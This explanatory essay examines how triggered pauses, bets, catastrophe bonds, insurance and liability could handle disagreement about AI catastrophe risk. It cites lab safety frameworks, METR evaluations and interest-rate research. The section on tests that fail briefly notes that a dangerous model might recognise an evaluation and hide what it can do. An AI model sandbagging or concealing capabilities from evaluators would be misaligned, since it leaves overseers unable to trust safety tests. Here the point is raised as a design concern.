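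The triggered pause also makes sense whichever party is right. If the true chance of failure is p, a flat pause changes the parties' combined payoff by 50p − 30, which is a gain only if p is above 60%. A triggered pause changes it by 20p, which is a gain if p is above zero.

David Lax and James Sebenius, who study negotiation, argued in the 1980s that different forecasts can help two sides reach agreement, since each can give way in the circumstances it considers unlikely. Negotiators often miss such deals. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are most likely to find them when they explore their differences thoroughly, and less likely when accountability and concern for the relationship are out of balance.

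The price a party demands for its promise is also evidence of its sincerity. A confident party that really puts the chance at 2% should want only slightly more than 0.6. If it holds out for 9, it is acting as though the chance were 30%, though it may just be bargaining hard. *Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) treats contingent contracts as bets between parties with different priors, and interprets menus of them as a way for one party to find out what the other believes. A regulator could let a lab choose between safety work that costs 3 now and a promise to pause, at a cost of 30, after a failed test. A lab that puts the chance of failure below 10% would choose the promise.

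### How to draft one

The best trigger is an event that would change both parties' estimates of the risk. Sceptics mostly want to see evidence of AI doing something dangerous, while worried experts want to know whether researchers can control it, so a trigger may need to combine both kinds of evidence. The example so far has assumed that the confident party gains nothing from the pause. Suppose instead that it would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, which a pause would prevent. At its usual risk estimate of 1%, the pause saves it an expected 10, but it loses 30 by pausing, for a net loss of 20. If a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 5, the party's estimate rises to 4.8% and the expected saving to 48, so it would want to pause even without the commitment. If it considers the test meaningless, it will still expect a net loss of 20 when the pause comes due.

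The parties also have to name who will run the test and decide what the result means. That person or body needs access to the models and must be able to announce the verdict without either side's permission.

The commitment should specify the response as precisely as the evidence that triggers it, including which training runs stop, for how long, and what would allow them to restart. A promise to take "appropriate measures" postpones negotiating these terms until one side has bad news to hide. But a very exact response may not suit an event that nobody foresaw. The parties could make a minimum response automatic, say three months without large training runs, and leave any extension to later talks.

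A longer commitment has a higher expected loss for the confident party. If that party estimates a 2% chance of failure each year, it should estimate 9.6% over five years, which raises its expected loss from 0.6 to 2.9. The commitment also needs a deadline for the test itself, after which a missing result counts as a failure. Otherwise a lab could avoid the trigger by never running the test.

Finally, the agreement has to give the confident party a reason to keep its promise after a model fails, because the party's loss from keeping it then rises from an expected 0.6 to a certain 30.

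### What existing commitments trigger

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed what he called *if-then commitments*. These would require a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability to delay the model until certain protections are in place. One of his examples was the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

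Several labs' safety frameworks follow this pattern. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, required safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability and during the development of one with "critical" capability. OpenAI's own leaders made the decisions under the framework, with advice from an internal group. Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy went further by requiring the company to halt training of a model that crossed a set level of capability until it was sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic replaced that pledge with more flexible responses in February 2026.

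The newer commitments and proposals differ in what triggers them and who decides:

| | Trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research | The company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress, plausibly because of AI | No fixed halt in training | Anthropic |
| Proposed US law on waiting periods | A company has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days before the model may help improve later ones | An agency could extend the wait |
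| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | It trains a model that advances the frontier | 14 days before such use | Anthropic |
| Paris Call | A serious incident | An alert shared with others | No common risk limit |

Anthropic's chief executive proposed the law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details of the speed limit and of Anthropic's shorter version. Anthropic will also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

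The waiting period is more like a flat pause than the triggered pause in the example. Every significantly better model sets it off, however safe the model looks, so a lab that is confident about safety cannot dismiss the delay as unlikely. The response depends on evidence only because the agency can lengthen the wait.

Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separated today's AI from one that nobody could stop, the waits would add up to only 84 days. But a wait can be worth more than the delay itself if evaluators use the time to find a reason for a longer one. Past evaluations suggest how long that takes. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access (about 14 calendar days) to test Claude Opus 5.5, and called the result preliminary. Its more thorough study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, within the proposed 60 to 90 days.

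Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a contingent commitment too, but it has no test, no date and no outside judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei now assigns some of the decisions to government, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

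The September essay also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. As in the US–China talks, the easiest agreement would be the one that least weakens each side's position in the race.

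Governments and companies have so far signed weaker agreements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and its duties are ongoing rather than triggered by a warning sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised it as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

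Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory can therefore ignore an alert without breaking its commitments.

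### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.9

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research shows how parties can argue about a trigger even when it contains a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July version of the policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

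The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less sure, giving a central estimate just below two and saying that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

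METR's own assessment, published on 5 November, did not settle the matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the following figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Way of reading the evidence | Speed-up | Is it at least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | no |
| Lower end of the 95% confidence interval | 1.5 | no |
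| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 2.8 | yes |
| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 | no |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. That falls short of the threshold if AI must account for the whole doubling, but might meet it if AI need only account for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

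Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes its explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. But a rival that had promised to pause when Anthropic reached two would have had good arguments for pausing in July, in November or not yet.

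The parties can prevent much of this by naming beforehand the benchmark, the comparison period and the statistic, such as METR's central estimate. They can also make the response gradual. If a party loses 30 units as soon as the estimate reaches 2, it can avoid the whole loss by arguing the estimate down from 2.0 to 1.9. If the loss instead grows by 3 units for each tenth between 1.5 and 2.5, the party avoids only 3 units by getting the same reduction.

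Even a precise rule needs a measurer whom both sides trust. Anthropic could veto METR's October review of another part of the August report but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For the November study, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but let METR share its main conclusions.

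Such an arrangement can work as a trigger because rivals need to know only the verdict, not the research secrets behind it. But they then have to take METR's word, and METR said its Opus 5.5 evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. An agreement between rivals would have to make someone responsible for verifying compliance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for outsiders to monitor: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Two labs could agree to use one of these as a trigger, but they would still have to choose the level that activates it.

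### Thresholds that change

A party can also escape a commitment by rewriting it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence of Anthropic's February revision, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, since the policy allowed the change but the people who had trusted it still lost something.

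Anthropic published four more versions of the policy between April and July (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes improve a commitment. The April revision defined the threshold for AI research more clearly after readers had found the original wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026), and a rule against all amendments would have prevented that clarification. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

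Anthropic could change its policy without anyone else's consent because the policy was a unilateral promise. Two parties to an agreement can require mutual consent to loosen any threshold, while letting either party tighten its own. A lab that makes a voluntary promise can imitate this by delaying any looser threshold until after its next model, so that it cannot move a limit it is about to reach. Publishing each change alongside the old text, as Anthropic does, makes any weakening visible but does not prevent it.

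### Tests that fail and evidence that arrives late

A dangerous model may pass its test because its developer trained it on similar questions, or because it recognises the test and hides what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that they might notice more often when they are being evaluated. If the test in the worked case caught only half of the models that should fail, the cautious party's expected gain would fall from 20 to 10.

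A lab's confidence that its models will pass a test is harder to interpret if the lab can influence the test. The lab may put the chance of failure at 2% because it thinks its models are safe or because it knows how to get them through, and in either case it would accept a deal that gives it little in return. The cautious party should therefore insist that somebody else choose the test and keep its contents secret. Evaluators embedded in the lab, with offices, badges and company laptops, could help because they would see how a model behaves in ordinary use as well as in tests. ABC News reports that Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. The parties can also add a second trigger that is harder to rig, such as a serious incident outside the lab.

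Accurate evidence can come too late. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by mid-July but published that view sixteen weeks later. If the pace of progress had really doubled, the company achieved as much in those sixteen weeks as it used to in thirty-two. A badly chosen trigger adds to the delay. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR objected to Anthropic's February risk report partly because the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. A commitment that took effect only at full automation would not cover that earlier period of acceleration.

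The obvious remedy is an earlier trigger. In the worked case, suppose the parties pause after a worrying result that falls short of failure, and the confident party sees a 10% chance of such a result. Its expected loss rises from 0.6 to 3, still far below the 20 or more that the cautious party expects to gain. Anthropic's threshold can also take effect early, because the company can meet it by expecting a doubling before observing one. This saves time but makes the trigger depend on a forecast, and rivals in a dispute would each have their own. A compulsory wait before a new model may be used avoids this problem because it starts without anyone having to find evidence of danger.

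### When a party would rather not comply

By the time a trigger occurs, the party that promised to pause may have more to lose by pausing than it expected. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying the company gave up its pledge because it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its share sale as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. A company in that position would have the most to lose by keeping its promise when its research was accelerating.

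One remedy is to make the promise depend on what rivals do as well. Anthropic's policy already has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Häggström notes that the company will not adopt the longer waiting period without guarantees that others will. He objects that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do. A lab that believed it was on that course would have to agree, but the confident party does not believe this.

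A promise is also fragile if it depends on what rivals do. If it lapses when any one of four competitors fails to match it, and each has an independent 90% chance of matching it, the promise has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of surviving. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected a coordinated slowdown. A promise to pause would be safer if each rival that stayed out shortened the pause rather than cancelling it. A law that applies to every lab in a country would remove the problem within that country.

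Between countries, the timing of concessions matters more. Suppose the cautious party in the worked case pays 5 in advance for the promise. After a failed test, the confident party can keep the 5 and save 30 by breaking its word. If the cautious party instead pays 35 only once the pause is in force, the confident party gains 5 by keeping its word. The cautious party then expects a gain of 0.4 × (50 − 35) = 6, compared with 15 from a fully trusted prepaid promise. It should choose the later payment if it thinks its rival is less than 55% likely to honour the prepaid promise. Deposits that a party forfeits for breaking its word serve the same purpose. Governments could also pay in kind, for example by releasing advanced chips in instalments as long as inspectors confirm that the pause continues.

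## Designing bets, bonds and liability for AI catastrophe

A lab or government that stands to lose money if it misjudges the risk of an AI catastrophe has a reason to judge it carefully, and its willingness to accept that possible loss is some evidence of what it believes. A bet is the simplest way to arrange this. Bonds, insurance and liability can have a similar effect at the scale of a company.

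### What a willing bet shows

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the *no-trade theorem*. Suppose traders do not enjoy risk for its own sake, share a prior, and have already made every mutually beneficial trade. Some of them then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that they would all accept a further trade, none of them can expect to gain from it.

Suppose a lab's new model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model has a 5% chance of failing a safety test and a bad one has a 35% chance. Only the lab knows which kind it has built, so the regulator puts the chance of failure at 20%. The lab offers to pay the regulator 6 if the model fails, in return for 1 if it passes. At 20%, the regulator would expect to gain 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. But the lab would expect to profit from this bet only if the model is good, so the regulator should lower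 its estimate to 5% when it hears the offer. It would then expect to lose 0.65, so it should refuse.

If the regulator understands all this and still accepts the bet, it and the lab may have different priors, or it may doubt that the lab knows its own model. The regulator may also want something other than the winnings, such as publicity or protection against a loss it would suffer anyway. Anyone inferring beliefs from a bet has to rule out these other motives first.

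### Repaying if the world survives

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the party that predicts it, because nobody would be left to collect. The usual solution is for the party that expects survival to pay first. The party that predicts extinction can spend the money now, and repays a larger sum if the world survives to an agreed date.

Let R be the repayment for each unit received. The cautious party sees an 80% chance of having to repay, so it gains if 0.8R is less than 1, or R is below 1.25. The confident party sees a 99% chance of being repaid, so it gains if 0.99R is more than 1, or R is above 1.01. Any repayment between 1.01 and 1.25 therefore benefits both. If each party could otherwise earn 3% a year above inflation for ten years, the range rises to between 1.36 and 1.68.

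The cautious party benefits only if it spends the money before the catastrophe it expects, so the confident party has reason to worry about repayment. Even at the highest repayment the cautious party would accept, the confident party loses on average if it sees more than a 19% chance of default in a world that survives. Setting the repayment date a year after the deadline would help, since the cautious party would have time to earn the money if it lost.

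The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. As Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control.

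Doubling $100 in about 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. The bet breaks even at a 27% chance of doom for someone who could otherwise borrow and lend at 3%, and at 50% for someone who pays no interest. His taking the bet therefore doesn't reveal whether Yudkowsky puts the risk at 60% or 95%. He also stated a motive other than money, asking Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities", since Caplan had never lost a public bet and could win this one only if humanity survived.

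Nobody else made the same bet with Caplan for nine years, until Greg Colbourn accepted $250 and agreed to repay an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Because less than four years remained, Colbourn is in effect paying more than 19% a year in interest. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 3% should accept those terms only if they put the risk of the world ending by then above about 44%. Colbourn had already made a separate bet of €10,000 on extinction by the end of 2027.

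### Borrowing from a bank instead

Caplan describes his first bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, which points to a serious objection. A worried person can borrow from a bank instead, and the bank does not charge extra for the risk that the world ends. If the bank lends at 3% a year above inflation, the cautious party can have one unit now and repay 1.34 in ten years, so it has no reason to promise a sceptic more. But the confident party, which can also earn 3%, wants at least 1.36. The range of repayments both would accept, from 1.36 to 1.68, therefore disappears, even though they disagree about AI as much as before.

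A bet becomes possible again if the cautious party can borrow only on worse terms than the sceptic. If it borrowed 1 from a bank at 5% a year, it would owe 1.63 after ten years, so it would agree to repay the sceptic any smaller amount. The agreed repayment then reflects the borrower's credit more than the risk from AI.

Caplan asks why people who expect doom are not borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. The cautious party puts the chance of doom at 20%, which justifies only a little borrowing. Suppose a person would otherwise spend 100 in each of two periods, can borrow without interest, and gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of spending, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. That person should borrow 11 if the chance of dying before the second period is 20%, 0.5 if it is 1%, and 82 if it is 90%. Caplan's question is therefore a fair one for people who are nearly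 certain of doom.

Such people may not find a lender. In a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one participant writes that he can get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Such a loan adds little, because the borrower could sell the collateral and spend the proceeds instead.

### Bets on nearer questions

Parties can avoid these difficulties by betting on an outcome that both expect to survive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of one such bet, made in August 2026. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Two others, including the economist Benjamin Moll, staked $240,000 that it will not.

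The bet is carefully drafted. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession does not count, and they divide output by the number of humans, even if official statistics some day include AI systems in the population. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute. But nobody has deposited any money, so payment in 2034 depends on the bettors' honour and reputations.

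At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. But money may be worth less to the winners in a much richer world. If a dollar were worth half as much to them, the break-even probability would rise to about 33%. The bet also measures beliefs about speed, not danger. It is still useful because the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration differed mainly in their expectations about speed.

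*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a smaller wager, of $5,000 against $25,000, on a crash by the end of 2026. The bettors define a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Someone who fears AI could sensibly take either side, because weak sales would suggest AI is less powerful than they feared.

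### Cowen's challenge to trade on the danger

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who worry about AI catastrophe should already be betting on it in financial markets, and that their failure to do so casts doubt on their beliefs. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he suggests selling some markets short or buying assets that gain when prices swing widely. Some of his opponents had insisted that the catastrophe would come as a complete surprise. Cowen replies that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, then neither events nor the worriers' own arguments will persuade the investors who move prices.

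In August 2026 Cowen made the challenge more specific. A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options and keeping everything else in ordinary investments. Cowen expects most bad scenarios to include a period of alarm when the owner could cash in.

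He was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will greatly help the economy, but who also sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Selling short would lose money if AI helped the economy and would be pointless if it killed everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and for most investors that matters more than whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 85%.

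Cowen's options could still protect such people in the scenarios where prices fall first, but the protection may be expensive. A 20% risk over ten years is about 2.2% a year. If half of all catastrophes began with a crash that left time to collect, a year's worth of options would have to pay about 90 times their price to break even on AI disasters alone. Crashes with other causes would pay too, and people often buy insurance that loses money on average. But they buy it because they expect to need the money, and someone about to die won't need it. Cowen's challenge is therefore strong against anyone who predicts a long, visible decline, but it shows very little against someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden end.

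### Interest rates as evidence

Interest rates may be more informative than share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer or to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise in both cases. A simple version of the relationship is

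real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every saver held the cautious party's belief, the extinction term would add 2.2 percentage points. With the confident party's belief, it would add 0.1. Growth has a much larger effect. If γ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to the 30% that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI would add 28 points.

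The risk of extinction still gives a single lender no reason to charge a higher interest rate, though it does give him a reason to spend his money instead of lending it. Interest rates rise only if many savers also spend instead of lending.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries to find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. In the original online version of their argument, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many researchers thought or markets were badly wrong.

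Rates have risen since. In March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but nowhere near the level that an imminent economic revolution would imply (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August it was around 3%. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that investors blamed the rise on heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, twice as much as in all of 2025.

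Analysts disagree about how much of the recent rise in long-term yields reflects beliefs about AI. The bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, considers government deficits the more likely cause. If AI had been holding yields up, they should have dropped when AI shares fell in November over the prospect of tighter regulation. They hardly moved, but this evidence covers only one week.

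*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. On average, yields on some long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that coincided with forecasters expecting general AI sooner. The interest-rate argument instead predicts that yields will rise if progress makes either rapid growth or extinction more likely.

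In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates from an earlier version of their results that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. This is implausible, because investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or at least 26% over a decade, and then sharply lower that estimate while AI was improving quickly.

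Björkegren also examined 23 releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around those releases and fell by about as much around 24 closed ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. If the pattern is real, it may reflect beliefs about who will profit from AI.

Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to make some people very rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. The gains go to owners of risky assets, and everyone else is willing to hold safe bonds at very low rates because they expect to consume less.

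### What prices cannot reveal about extinction

Even a perfectly measured market reaction could not show that investors fear extinction. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the earlier version of their study, compares "doom" with "bliss", a world so rich that nobody needs savings. Investors would have no use for a bond's repayment in either case, so the two prospects affect prices identically, and a rise in yields could reflect either one.

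Beliefs about extinction risk do not change the relative value of two assets that pay out on the same date and only if humanity survives. Suppose a bond and a share will each be worth 100 in ten years if humanity survives, and nothing otherwise. Leaving interest aside, a buyer who puts the chance of extinction at 20% values both at 80, and one who puts it at 1% values both at 99. An investor who sells shares and holds bonds because he fears extinction therefore gains nothing, even if he is right.

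A worried minority would also be hard to detect in interest rates. If people with the cautious party's belief owned a tenth of all savings and everyone else shared the confident party's belief, the real rate would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher than if everyone were confident. The actual real rate rose by about that much between March and August 2026, for reasons that analysts still dispute. Present rates are reasonable evidence that few investors expect 30% growth soon, but they tell us almost nothing about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 5%.

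### Deposits, bonds and insurance

Because we can learn so little from markets, a regulator might require developers to stake money on their own risk estimates. The trigger for payment must be an incident that leaves courts and banks working, such as an AI system causing more than $10 billion of damage. For simplicity, we assume each party considers this incident as likely as catastrophe.

A developer could deposit 100 with a third party and forfeit it after an incident. A developer that puts the chance of an incident at 1% expects to lose 1, while one that puts it at 20% expects to lose 20. A developer that claims to believe the 1% figure should therefore agree to the deposit in return for any concession worth slightly more than 1, such as faster approval of its next model. If it refuses a concession worth 5, it may believe the chance is above 5%, or it may object to having its money tied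 up. If it could earn 10% a year on the money and the deposit pays 4%, tying up 100 costs it 6 a year, much more than it expects to forfeit.

*Catastrophe bonds* use investors' money instead. Investors put up 100, which a trustee keeps in safe assets, and the developer pays them a premium on top of the interest. If the incident occurs, the investors' 100 goes to the victims. Insurers have used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s. Investors who think the chance of the incident is 1% would want a premium of at least 1, and those who think it is 20% would want at least 20. A confident developer that finds the premium too high can put up part of the money itself.

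Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, but only up to the value of its assets. The lab in the earlier example spends 10 and receives 30 if there is no catastrophe, while a catastrophe costs everyone else 1,000. The next table shows the lab's expected profit under different rules, assuming insurers charge premiums equal to their expected losses.

| Rule | Confident lab | Cautious lab |
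|---|---|---|
| No liability | 19.7 | 14 |
| Full liability | 9.7 | −186 |
| Liability, but the lab can pay only 50 | 19.2 | 4 |
| Full insurance, insurer estimates 1% | 9.7 | 4 |
| Full insurance, insurer estimates 5% | −30.3 | −36 |

Full liability would stop the cautious lab. But if bankruptcy limits a lab's loss to 50, the lab ignores the other 950 in damages, and both labs go ahead. Compulsory insurance makes labs account for the full 1,000 again, using the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own. The confident lab, which puts the risk at 1%, then goes ahead only if the insurer puts it below about 2%.

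Insurers can go bankrupt too. If an insurer estimates a 5% chance of disaster, a policy that promises 1,000 should cost 50. But an insurer with reserves of 100 can lose only 100, so it could charge 5 and still cover its expected loss. A regulator would have to check the reserves or make insurers share large losses. Insurers also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since none would pay out afterward. Tan argues that liability can still deter a developer, because the developer cannot tell whether a failure would be survivable, but this works only if small and total disasters have the same causes.

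### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to charge for harms that nobody could ever pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts award extra, punitive damages after a smaller disaster that could have been much worse. The developer would thus pay in advance for the catastrophe it risked. To make it bear the whole expected harm, the award for each near miss would have to be

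(chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) / chance of a near miss

Suppose a catastrophe would again cost 1,000 and there is a 40% chance of a near miss. A court that accepts the confident party's 1% estimate of catastrophe risk would award 25, which a lab with assets of 50 could pay. A court that accepts the cautious party's 20% would award 500, ten times the lab's assets. The judge or jury therefore has to choose a probability, which is what the parties disagree about. Awards also have to be larger when near misses are rarer. If the chance of a near miss were 4%, even the confident party's estimate would call for an award of 250, five times the lab's assets.

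Weil acknowledges the last problem in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. He adds that a leading lab cannot sensibly be held liable when its progress makes rivals hurry and cut corners. Weil also wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. Otherwise a lab could save money by preventing only the visible accidents, which would leave the danger as great as before and remove the warnings.

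### What exists in 2026

Most of this remains a proposal. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explained in 2024 that American law generally required victims to prove negligence and tightly limited punitive damages. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, prefers strict liability, the rule that people who keep tigers or use dynamite must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. He was still making the case in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk on combining strict liability with punitive damages and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

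The European Union is closer to strict liability. Its 2024 directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Victims must show that a product was defective but need not prove negligence. Individuals can claim compensation for harms such as injury and damaged property, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Financial instruments have attracted less interest. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper on AI and asset prices with analysis and text by AI agents, calls financial approaches to AI disaster "strikingly under-discussed" and says frictions severely limit the existing ones. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law with five elements, none of which requires a deposit or insurance.

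Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. The fund can compensate victims even if one operator goes bankrupt, but the act caps the industry's total liability, now at roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for damage above the cap.

### Whether a state can be bound

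A government can write the rules that apply to a lab, but if it built dangerous AI itself, it would be liable in its own courts only as far as it chose to be. People can sue the United States for its employees' negligence only because Congress allowed this in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which also rules out punitive damages.

States sometimes accept liability to one another by treaty. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not negligent. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar convention for AI would suit a state confident that its AI is safe, since it should expect to pay almost nothing. But the Soviet payment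 was small, so it doesn't show that a great power would pay for a catastrophe.

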